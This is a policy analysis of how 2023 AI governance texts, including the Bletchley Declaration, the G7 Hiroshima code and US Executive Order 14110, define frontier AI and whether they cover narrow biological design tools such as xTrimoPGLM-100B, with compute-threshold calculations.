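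The White House published a second version in September, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It compared a new model with the signing company's own best model instead of the best in the industry. Read literally, this could have covered the next protein generator from a company that made only protein generators, if such a company had signed. But the introduction still described the commitments as applying to generative foundation models.

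On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. This definition, which determined which companies could join, did not require a model to be dangerous. The Forum later adopted a looser test. *Our mission*, on the Forum's website, now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. An unusually hazardous general-purpose model could qualify through those assessments, but a narrow model could not qualify at all.

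### How the three test systems fare

| | GPT-4-class language model | xTrimoPGLM-100B | Small chemistry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Probably not GPT-4 itself, but its successors | Probably not | No |
| White House, July 2023 | Only if more powerful than GPT-4 | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Only if more capable than GPT-4 | No | No |

The two July definitions from Washington and the industry covered only new models that exceeded the existing frontier, which included GPT-4. GPT-4 also used only about a fifth of the computation in the appendix's example threshold. All three texts were written for its successors.

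Of the two narrow systems, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has the stronger case for coverage under the proposal. It is large, it generates new sequences, and researchers can adapt it to many biological tasks. But Anderljung and colleagues would cover it only if a regulator accepted protein sequences as broad data, and the model's training compute was less than a hundredth of their example threshold. They would not cover the small chemistry model, which they give as an example of a system to leave to other laws.

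## The UK summit's scope statement

On 25 September 2023, about five weeks before delegates met at Bletchley Park, the British government published a short introduction to the summit that included some narrow AI in the summit's scope. It updated the page until 31 October. According to its log, the updates corrected one date and added a summary of events and a list of attendees, but did not change the scope.

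### Frontier AI, and narrow AI "in some cases"

In the introduction, the UK government counted a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it could match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The word "match" brought in GPT-4, which the July definitions from the White House and the Frontier Model Forum had left out.

The definition is relative, so a model such as GPT-4 stops meeting it once better models appear, even though the model is as hazardous as before.

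The government said it had chosen which systems to discuss "based on the risks they may pose". It expected the most dangerous capabilities to appear at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, "in some cases", in specific narrow AI. Later it was more cautious, saying that certain harms were most likely at the frontier "or in a small number of cases through very specific narrow systems". Narrow AI was therefore an exception from the start, and the government offered no test for recognising such cases.

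The label "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" comes from a diagram of the scope, which the UK government spelled out in words in its October discussion paper. The diagram has four entries:

- In scope: narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as AI models for bioengineering.
- In scope: frontier AI, such as cutting-edge large language models.
- Out of scope: low-risk narrow systems.
- Out of scope: foundation models below the frontier.

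The diagram sorts narrow systems by danger but general-purpose systems by capability, so a general-purpose model below the frontier is out of scope however dangerous it is. For example, the July proposal's footnote on fine-tuning might have covered an older, freely downloadable language model that someone had trained further on virology, but the British diagram leaves it out. The government presumably relied on the fact that more capable general-purpose models tend to be more dangerous.

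The three test systems and AlphaFold fit on the diagram as follows:

| System | Place on the diagram | Why |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-class language model | In scope | It matched the best general-purpose models of 2023 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Probably in scope | It can design proteins, which is close to the government's own example, but nobody had established what harm it made possible |
| Small chemistry model | Probably in scope | It proposed thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity |
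| AlphaFold | Unclear | It predicts the shapes of proteins and does not design them, but the government later listed AlphaFold 2 among biological design tools |

None of the July definitions covered the small chemistry model, but a scope based on danger can include it, even if it runs on an old desktop computer. Someone then has to judge how dangerous each system is, and the example of "AI models for bioengineering" is little help with that, because it also describes a model that improves the enzymes in washing powder.

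Readers also had trouble telling which systems counted as frontier AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, included the image generator DALL·E 3, while the British discussion paper treated it as narrow. The Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research organisation, concluded in its recommendations for the summit that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was frontier AI, but the British paper's first example of frontier AI was the models behind ChatGPT.

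### The argument from uncertainty

The government gave its reason for including narrow AI in one sentence. It said that nobody could fully predict how the technology would develop, so nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general-purpose AI that uses narrow AI as a tool.

It was unclear which AI systems were riskiest, which was a good reason not to define the summit's scope entirely by generality. The toxic-molecule experiment had shown that a narrow system could be worrying, and there was still little evidence on the risks of language models.

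But uncertainty does not show how much attention narrow AI deserves, or which narrow systems to examine. It also applies to the systems the diagram excludes, since an older foundation model or an apparently harmless narrow system might be riskier than expected. To keep the agenda manageable, the government also had to judge which systems were already dangerous, and it did not explain how it would do so.

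Anderljung and colleagues had argued in July that the harm from dangerous narrow models was foreseeable, and had left those models to other laws. The British argument is compatible with theirs, because a developer may well foresee that someone could misuse a particular toxicity model even if governments cannot foresee whether the worst systems in five years will be of that kind. Foreseeability matters most when deciding which law should apply to a developer, but the summit had no power to make rules. It was for investigation and discussion, and uncertainty matters more when deciding what to investigate.

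The point about tools is more specific and, for biology, more persuasive. The October discussion paper cites ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gave a language model access to specialist chemistry programs. A narrow system that is harmless by itself might matter in such a combination. AlphaFold, for example, could belong in the discussion because of what a language model might do with its predictions. The diagram does not allow for this because it classifies each narrow system by its own capabilities.

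### "Narrow" as a word for applications

The government introduced the argument from uncertainty with a sentence about "use cases", which it also called narrow AI. A use case is a particular application, such as a bank using a language model to assess loans. Uncertainty about how general the riskiest systems will be is a reason to examine specialised models, but it has no obvious connection with applications of this kind.

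The PDF version, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, uses the phrase "certain use cases", which is only slightly clearer. The glossary uses "narrow" in both ways, defining narrow AI as AI designed for a specific task and saying that frontier AI can "enable narrow use cases".

The two versions of the glossary also differ. In the PDF, what a narrow system learns does not automatically transfer "to a wide variety of tasks". The web version omits those words, so what a narrow system learns does not automatically transfer at all. This matters for a large protein model, whose learning carries over readily from one biological task to another. Such a model is narrow under the PDF's definition but may not be under the web version's, even though it is far from general enough to count as frontier AI.

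The confusion had practical consequences, because British policy treated applications of AI differently from dangerous models. In a policy paper of March 2023, the government planned for existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped prepare the summit as the Prime Minister's representative, described this plan to MPs a week after the summit as a "sector-led approach to narrow AI" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

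Clifford told the committee that AI mostly made existing problems bigger and did not create new kinds of problem, with frontier general-purpose AI "the one exception". Medicines had to be safe whether a person or a machine had designed them, so their regulator might need more skills and staff but did not need new powers. He summarised government policy as letting companies "go to the races" if they were not building extremely capable general-purpose models, since they were not doing anything unusually dangerous.

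Clifford was answering questions about regulators and small businesses, and nothing suggests he had biological design tools in mind. Still, his account leaves out narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, which the government had included in the summit's scope six weeks earlier. His example of medicines also shows why existing regulators do not cover this risk. A medicines regulator checks whether a drug is safe for patients and has no particular reason to ask what else the software that designed it could produce.

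### The October discussion paper

The government published *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper on capabilities and risks, on 25 October. Eight outside experts commented on it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The government stressed that the paper was neither official policy nor a statement of the experts' views.

The paper reproduces the scope diagram, which includes bioengineering models, but almost immediately excludes narrow AI. The UK government explained that the paper's "limited focus" left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, which could not perform as wide a variety of tasks. The exclusion therefore depends only on breadth. The paper does not assess whether any of the three is dangerous, although the diagram sorts narrow systems by whether they are.

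The paper discusses narrow systems again in one paragraph of its section on biological and chemical weapons. It warns that people could use frontier AI together with biological design tools, such as AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. According to the paper, such tools could already produce new proteins with a single simple function and help to engineer biological agents with several desired properties. Developers often released them openly, which made safeguards difficult. Frontier AI could make the tools easier to use by giving them instructions, and might one day have similar abilities itself.

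The paragraph relies heavily on Sandbrink's paper and on the then-unpublished NTI report on AI and the life sciences. It fairly summarizes what biosecurity specialists were saying at the time, but it treats biological design tools mainly as adding to the risk from frontier AI. It does not separately discuss the possibility that a trained scientist might misuse a design tool without help from a chatbot, which was Sandbrink's main worry about such tools.

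The paper covers language models much more thoroughly than biological design tools. It discusses how language models might explain laboratory work, help when an experiment fails and direct laboratory robots. It also notes that the evidence was weak, since experts disagreed about how much risk AI added and no study had yet compared language models with an ordinary web search. The paper has no similar review of the evidence on biological design tools. Delegates who relied on it would have learned that these tools existed and were hard to safeguard, but little about which ones to worry about.

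An annex by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used the same general-purpose definition of frontier AI. More than 50 experts had contributed to the annex since April. According to GO-Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the definition in practice meant mainly foundation models built as very large transformer neural networks.

### The programme, the roundtables and the events beforehand

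The UK government published the programme on 16 October. The first day included four sessions on risk, which covered misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Each session's title referred to frontier AI. Biosecurity came up only in the misuse session, as a risk from "recent and next generation frontier AI models". Four more sessions covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

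The eight summaries published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not mention narrow AI or biological design tools. The group on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The group's summary does not discuss what skilled scientists might do with specialised tools.

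The session on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came closest to the subject. Its participants noted that models would be able to gain capabilities by connecting to other systems, in more combinations than anyone could test before release. This resembles the government's point about narrow AI as a tool. They also noted that nobody can withdraw an openly available model once it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. The same is true of a protein-design tool that a university has put online, but the summary does not make this connection. Participants in the session for scientists thought that a model's size mattered when deciding whether to release it openly. A rule based on size would do little about small biological models.

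The UK government published a second set of summaries for the following day, which covered elections, disinformation, skills and the benefits of AI. Narrow AI does not appear in these either, though some of the applications mentioned, such as detecting fraud or diagnosing cancer, might use it.

These summaries are all short and the sessions were closed, so a delegate may have raised biological design tools without the summaries mentioning it. The summit's results are better evidence of the participants' priorities. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to test the next generation of models before release. Participants also suggested more ambitious ideas for later summits, including a rule that developers must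 prove a model safe before deploying it, perhaps once it reached certain capability thresholds. Such a rule could in principle apply to a biological model, though nobody appears to have proposed that.

The UK government's guidance for companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), followed the same pattern. It encouraged frontier AI organisations to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reported that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had done so, and the chair's summary adds Inflection. All seven developed general-purpose models. Google DeepMind also made AlphaFold, but it was on the list as a frontier developer.

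In the weeks before the summit, the government and its partners also held events for businesses, academics, charities and others. Biological design tools were most likely to come up at a Royal Society workshop on 25 October about AI risks across the scientific disciplines. The UK government's summary covers all 24 events together and does not mention these tools. Participants raised risks that were "not associated exclusively with the frontier", but their examples were deepfakes, online abuse, financial crime, job losses, bias and autonomous weapons.

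Clifford's evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee suggests why general-purpose models received nearly all the attention. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times as much investment, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. Governments therefore had a deadline, and the number of companies they had to deal with was manageable. Nine developers of large language models joined the testing agreement: the seven that had signed the White House commitments, the French company Mistral, and a company led by Elon Musk.

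Biological design tools had neither of these advantages. There was no particular upcoming release that everyone could prepare for, and the developers were too numerous and scattered to reach a similar agreement within a few months. This would explain why the summit produced no commitments on narrow AI, but not why the discussion paper, which needed nobody's agreement, contained so little about it.

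### Critics of the summit's focus

Criticism of the scope began within hours of its publication, and nearly all of it was about everyday harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* collected several early reactions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, thought a focus on frontier AI risked overlooking many other important harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested election misinformation, deepfake abuse, workers' rights, privacy and the interests of creative workers as other priorities. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, and Allan Nixon, a former adviser to the Prime Minister, also found the focus too narrow.

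In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had already criticized the word "frontier" as an undefinable and constantly moving target that exempted existing models from scrutiny. The objection was fair for definitions that covered only future models. It applies less well to the British definition, which included the best models already in use, although the models that count as best keep changing.

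Criticism sharpened during the summit. US Vice-President Kamala Harris, speaking at the American embassy in London on the first day, asked whether losing health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not an existential threat to the person who lost it. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described a wider suspicion among civil society groups that powerful companies had taken over the subject of AI safety. Most of the groups in London for the summit had not been invited and met at the British Library instead. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* reported that trade unions and civil society organisations were calling the event a "missed opportunity", partly because it favoured speculative future risks over existing harms.

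The government had anticipated some of this in September, when it left bias, misinformation and job losses to domestic policy and existing international bodies. It makes some sense to limit the agenda of a two-day meeting when other institutions already cover the rest. But the strength of that argument depends on what those institutions were doing, and Edwards pointed out that the British policy paper the government referred people to made no changes to regulation.

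In practice the government also made some concessions on scope. The September introduction had named only misuse and loss of control, but by 27 October the government was describing societal harms as part of the summit's focus too. The programme included a session on the integration of AI into society.

After the summit, Clifford told a committee of MPs that he considered bias a safety risk. Officials had opened one roundtable with a demonstration in which a language model gave less ambitious advice to people who appeared to be working class. Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, said that press reports had greatly exaggerated the division between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, valued the work on frontier models but kept asking whether regulators had the powers to deal with AI already in use.

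The scope also had defenders. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, told the Science Media Centre that it was appropriate and suitably limited. The Centre for Future Generations argued that frontier AI deserved separate treatment because it differed in kind from other AI. Mimi Yates of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the distinction between frontier and narrow AI in comments to PoliticsHome. But she saw narrow AI as an opportunity to transform the economy, and feared that the government would pay it too little attention.

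Critics and defenders of the summit's scope largely ignored the dangerous narrow systems that it formally included. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the summit would focus only on frontier AI, although the same article quoted the phrase about "very specific narrow systems". CSIS praised the government for precisely limiting the scope to foundation models at the research frontier. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a summary for readers who followed AI safety closely, did mention the narrow systems. People who wanted a wider agenda pushed instead to add bias, elections and jobs, and the agenda did widen in that direction. No comparable group argued publicly for including biological design tools.

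### Who proposed including narrow AI

None of the government's published papers on the summit names the person or organisation that proposed including narrow AI, and Clifford and Mian did not identify anyone in their evidence to Parliament. The five objectives that the government published on 4 September refer only to frontier AI or to AI in general, but the introduction, published three weeks later, mentions narrow AI. The proposal cannot have come from the public events that the government listed, because these began later, on 2 October, with an online question-and-answer session with Clifford.

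The suggestion to include narrow AI could have come from British officials, outside biosecurity experts, or the other countries and leading AI companies that the government was talking to during September. In August the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and its partners at the Alan Turing Institute had urged the government to pay particular attention to frontier AI and to AI in sensitive domains, and Sandbrink's work on biological design tools was already circulating. The resemblance suggests that either could have been the source, but does not prove it. The July proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, to which Bristows traced much of the summit's focus, is an unlikely source because it left out narrow models.

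Clifford told the committee that the definition of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" before the process began. When Clark asked which parts of the final communiqué had been hardest to agree, Clifford declined to describe the negotiations. He said that questions remained open about open-source models, the breadth of the term "safety" and the concentration of AI development in a few countries, but he did not mention narrow AI.

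## The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code of conduct

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. The UK government lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria among them. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Britain alone had issued the September scope statement, but all these governments accepted the declaration, including its one sentence on narrow AI.

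The declaration is not binding. In it, the governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", but set no penalties or reporting duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Can a global framework regulate AI ethics* described the result as "a collective aspiration" and contrasted it with the EU's planned AI Act, which would bind companies. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reported that one policymaker said binding international rules on AI were unlikely. So the declaration's wording mainly affects what governments agreed to study and discuss.

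### The sentence on narrow AI

The sentence places "particular safety risks" at the "frontier" of AI and then explains what the frontier is. The explanation has four parts, in this order:

- the main category: very capable general-purpose models, with foundation models among them
- an addition: "relevant specific narrow AI"
- a condition on the narrow AI: it "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm"
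- a closing test: to "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models"

The declaration does not define "relevant". The sentences that follow discuss misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so narrow AI is presumably relevant if it bears on those risks. Without the word "relevant", the description of narrow AI would also cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants, because it does not specify how severe the harm must be.

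"Specific" is no clearer. The governments may have meant particular systems to be identified individually, though they didn't assign anyone to do this. Or the word may just repeat "narrow", since the UK government's glossary defines narrow AI as AI designed for a specific task. "Could exhibit" is easier to interpret, and means that a system can qualify before anyone has shown that it is harmful.

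Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on an earlier draft of the sentence, dated 16 October, that Bloomberg had seen. It placed the risks at the frontier "of general-purpose AI", and "in some cases" in specific narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities". It did not yet include the closing test. By 1 November the negotiators had replaced "in some cases" with "relevant", and "dangerous capabilities" with capabilities that cause harm.

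They also changed the frontier "of general-purpose AI" to the frontier "of AI". In the draft, narrow AI was a source of risk separate from the frontier, but in the final text it can be part of the frontier. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes the whole sentence, including narrow AI, to explain what the frontier means. The change in wording is significant because most of what the governments went on to promise concerns "frontier AI".

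### What a narrow system has to match

The closing test is manageable for language models, which developers routinely compare on the same exams and programming tasks. It is much harder to say what a protein model should match. In 2023 a protein model could design an enzyme far better than GPT-4 but, unlike GPT-4, could not write an essay. There are at least five ways to read the test.

The test is most naturally read as not applying to narrow AI. The declaration's words about narrow AI stand between dashes, and without them the sentence defines the frontier almost exactly as the UK government had in September, when the test clearly applied to general-purpose models. The negotiators appear to have inserted the narrow AI clause into that older definition. On this reading, a narrow system would count as frontier AI if it were relevant and potentially harmful.

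If the test does apply, it might require a narrow system to match the best models in overall capability. No narrow system could do so, because it would then be general-purpose. It usually couldn't match them on scale either, since narrow systems tend to be smaller and cheaper to train, as a policy paper from the Ditchley Foundation (2024) notes. This reading leaves the words about narrow AI without effect, which is a good reason to reject it.

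The comparison could instead be with how well general-purpose models perform the narrow system's own task. Almost any competent specialised system would have passed that test in 2023, as even a chess program plays better chess than GPT-4. Only the condition about harm would then have limited which systems were in scope. A protein model could also drop out of scope as general-purpose models get better at biology, while remaining just as hazardous.

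Another option is to compare a narrow system with the best in its own field. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", though it expects most of them to be built around a broad foundation model. xTrimoPGLM would qualify as one of the leading protein models of its day. The small chemistry model probably would not qualify as a leader, since hundreds of companies were using AI in the same field, but a system can be hazardous without being the best of its kind.

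Finally, the test might be whether a narrow system makes as much harm possible as the most advanced models do. This fits the declaration's purpose well, but nobody had measured the harm from either kind of system. The threshold might be low, since GPT-4 made attacks only "slightly easier" according to the UK government's summary of the session on misuse.

The five readings give different results for the three test systems:

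| Reading of the closing test | GPT-4-class language model | xTrimoPGLM-100B | Small chemistry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not apply to narrow AI | In | In, if it could cause harm | Probably in |
| Match the best models overall | In | Out | Out |
| Match general-purpose models at the system's own task | In | In, if it could cause harm | Probably in |
| Match the best systems in the same field | In | In, if it could cause harm | Probably out |
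| Make as much harm possible as the best models | In | Unknown | Unknown |

The word "today's" is also ambiguous, though this is a smaller problem. The governments more likely meant the best models at any given time, since the chair's summary of the summit describes the frontier as "constantly moving". But the word could refer to the declaration's date, November 2023, and then any general-purpose model as good as GPT-4 would count permanently.

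### What the governments undertook to do

The declaration contains a general promise to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", which covers narrow systems of every kind. Its more concrete undertakings are about frontier AI, and four of them could apply to dangerous narrow AI if it counts as frontier AI.

The commitment to identify shared risks fits biological design tools best. The governments agreed to build a common scientific understanding of "AI safety risks of shared concern", and had already named biotechnology as an area of special concern. Studying these tools would fall well within that commitment, and governments could do it without first deciding which tools were dangerous.

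The governments also agreed to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries, while recognising that their approaches might differ. Under this commitment, a country could set rules for biological models, as the United States had just done, but it did not have to. The accompanying measures include safety-testing tools and public research, both of which could be useful for narrow AI, and more transparency from "private actors" developing frontier capabilities. That wording fits companies much better than the public universities that build many biological tools.

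The undertaking on developers' responsibility is harder to apply. It gives a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to those developing frontier capabilities, especially systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". GPT-4 was unusually powerful in 2023, and xTrimoPGLM arguably was within biology. The chemistry model was worrying because of what its users used it to look for, but it was not unusually powerful. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) takes the developers to be mainly well-resourced technology companies and does not discuss narrow AI.

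The next sentence of the declaration applies more widely, encouraging "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce potentially harmful capabilities, particularly to prevent misuse. These actors could easily include a university laboratory about to release a protein-design tool, but the governments encouraged this openness without requiring it.

The fourth undertaking is to support an international network of research on "frontier AI safety". Whether this includes biological tools again depends on how one reads the definition.

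### The chair's statements of 2 November

The British government, as chair of the summit, published three more documents the next day. They show how its officials used the definition.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) was the document most likely to produce new knowledge about narrow AI. It announced an international scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, as part of the commitment to a shared understanding of risk. The statement describes the report's scope as "narrowly defined" and limits it to the latest research on the risks and capabilities of "frontier AI models", without mentioning narrow systems. The declaration's broader definition arguably carries over, since the statement cites the declaration, but nothing in the statement suggests that the report should cover biological design tools.

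The report was also meant to summarise existing research rather than produce new material. Even with a wider scope, it would have been of limited use for biological tools, because hardly anyone had assessed their risks. The governments could have asked the writers to identify that gap, since the statement asked them to set out research priorities.

The wording of the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more open to narrow AI, because it refers to frontier AI "as described in the Bletchley Declaration", and that description mentions narrow AI. The statement records a session in which ten countries and the EU, but not China, discussed testing the next generation of models before and after release. But the companies that took part developed general-purpose models, and governments planned to test models developed within their own countries with those companies' cooperation. Google DeepMind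 could have offered a successor to AlphaFold for testing, but the statement does not indicate that anyone asked it to.

The third document, the chair's summary from the UK government, credits the declaration with "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI". It does not mention narrow AI either. Within a day of agreeing to include some narrow systems, the organisers were again writing as though the frontier consisted of general-purpose models. The summary welcomes a code of conduct that the G7 published two days before the summit, and reports that participants expected the code to set a baseline for "developers at the forefront of AI".

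### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) all joined the Bletchley Declaration. Their code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which they had launched under Japan's presidency earlier in 2023. The code offers voluntary guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". Companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it.

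The code does not mention narrow AI, but it does not require a system to be general-purpose either. The word "including" introduces foundation models and generative AI as examples, and in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, Crouse (2023) also read the code as focused on these systems but not limited to them. The code does limit its scope to the "most advanced" systems, but the G7 did not say whether a system must be among the most advanced of all AI or only in its own field. The declaration's closing test has the same problem.

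On the second interpretation, there is a good case that xTrimoPGLM is covered, because it is a leading protein model that generates new sequences. A GPT-4-class language model is covered on either interpretation. The small chemistry model generates new molecules, but software that ran on a seven-year-old desktop computer was not among the most advanced by any ordinary standard. The code therefore leaves out the one narrow system whose possible misuse had been concretely demonstrated. A system's hazard affects how much its developer should do, since the actions are meant to be "commensurate to the risks", but it does not bring a less advanced system into scope.

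The G7's October draft, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, had a wider scope. It applied to "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", without the word "most", so the chemistry model could have qualified as generative AI. The draft also asked developers to put safeguards on training data that "could result in harmful model capabilities". For a biological model, this might have meant leaving out data on what makes a virus spread. The corresponding principle in the final version of 30 October, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, is about personal data, intellectual property and harmful bias.

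The code lists eleven actions, beginning with testing before release. Under the code, developers should pay attention to chemical and biological risks, such as the ways AI could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. Sandbrink associated this danger with language models. The code does not separately mention that a design tool could help a skilled scientist make something worse than existing weapons, though its wording is broad enough to include this. Another item covers the effects of "system interaction and tool use", which could include a language model operating a biological tool. The G7's own example was a system that controls physical equipment.

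Some of the other actions suit biological tools poorly. The security measures are meant to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release" of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. They do little about a laboratory that deliberately puts its weights online.

In its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* of December 2023, the G7 also asked those who provide or use AI to follow its eleven existing principles where relevant, and added a twelfth on responsible use. The principles still applied only to "advanced AI systems".

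The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects voluntary reports on compliance, which are evidence of how developers have interpreted the code's scope. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the first 19 organisations to report included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several telecoms companies, but none known mainly for biological models. In May 2026 the OECD simplified the process for smaller organisations. More than 50 then pledged to report, and the list published by the OECD (2026) includes Qubit Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company. Tech.eu's *Qubit Pharmaceuticals harnesses quantum AI to crack chemistry’s greatest challenges* (2025) describes the company's FeNNix-Bio1 as a foundation model trained on millions of molecular simulations.

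The pledge suggests that at least one specialised developer thinks it can take part in the process. But the pledge is weak evidence of what "most advanced" means, because the OECD now invites companies that only use AI, and a preparatory school was among the first 19 organisations to report.

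## The US executive order and its threshold for biological models

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published as the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required developers to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if they used "primarily biological sequence data". The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code set no such thresholds, leaving readers to work out which narrow systems they covered.

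The order does not explain either figure. The higher figure matches the example that Anderljung and colleagues gave in July. A lower threshold for biology makes sense because biological models are much smaller than language models, and no known biological model came within a factor of 100 of the general threshold. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, fell below the general threshold, while a protein model could exceed the biological one with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's computation.

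### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and how they protected it from attackers
- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they protected those
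- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and ways to misuse a model, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company only had to describe tests it had already run on certain subjects, such as whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. A laboratory that had never tested its protein model for misuse would have had no results to report. The reporting rules also did not require a licence, so a developer could report a worrying result and still release the model.

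The list of test topics suited language models better than biological design tools. It included "lowering the barrier to entry" for biological weapons, but not Sandbrink's main fear about design tools, which was that skilled users might make something worse than existing weapons.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, but it would reach 10²³, the threshold for biological models, in less than 17 minutes. A developer could therefore train a biological model above that threshold on a far smaller cluster, and reports on clusters would do little to reveal it.

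### A broad definition and a narrow threshold

The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines by five conditions:

1. The developer trained the model on broad data.
2. The model generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting hidden parts of it.
3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
4. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
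5. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

One of the order's examples of the fifth condition is a model that substantially helps non-experts design or acquire biological weapons. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such use.

The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B meets the second and third conditions, since it learned from unlabelled sequences and has 100 billion parameters. It may not meet the first and fourth, because its training data and uses all lie within biology. Nobody had established whether it met the fifth. On a strict reading, hardly any biological sequence model would be a dual-use foundation model, and the threshold of 10²³ would cover almost no models.

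Section 4.2(b) suggests a different reading. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting requirements applied to "any model" above the thresholds, and the section does not repeat the five conditions. Epoch AI took this to mean that developers had to report both categories of model in the meantime, whether or not a biological model was useful outside biology. This is the better reading, because the drafters are unlikely to have written a special threshold for biological models and then excluded nearly all of them by definition.

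The order added a biological threshold to a reporting system designed around general-purpose models. Each report was supposed to describe the company's "dual-use foundation models", so a university spin-off with a large protein model would have had to answer questions about a category that arguably did not include its model. The drafters could have avoided this by adding a second definition for biological models.

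The interim thresholds did not depend on how dangerous a model was, so they would have covered a large model of plant genomes but not a small model trained on data about what makes viruses spread.

### The calculation for xTrimoPGLM-100B

Training compute for these models is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens because, for each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust its parameters.

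xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters, or 10¹¹, and its developers trained it on one trillion tokens, or 10¹². So:

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³

A total of 6 × 10²³ operations is six times the biological threshold and less than a hundredth of the general one. The hardware provides a rough check on this figure. According to Epoch AI, the developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. To perform that many operations in those 163 days, each chip had to average about 5.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is well within what an A100 can do.

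By the same formula, a model trained on one trillion tokens needed about 17 billion parameters to reach the threshold. A model with only 5 billion parameters would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10²³ operations, if trained on four trillion tokens. That model would not have the "tens of billions of parameters" required by section 3(k), which is another way a model could meet the threshold or the definition but not both.

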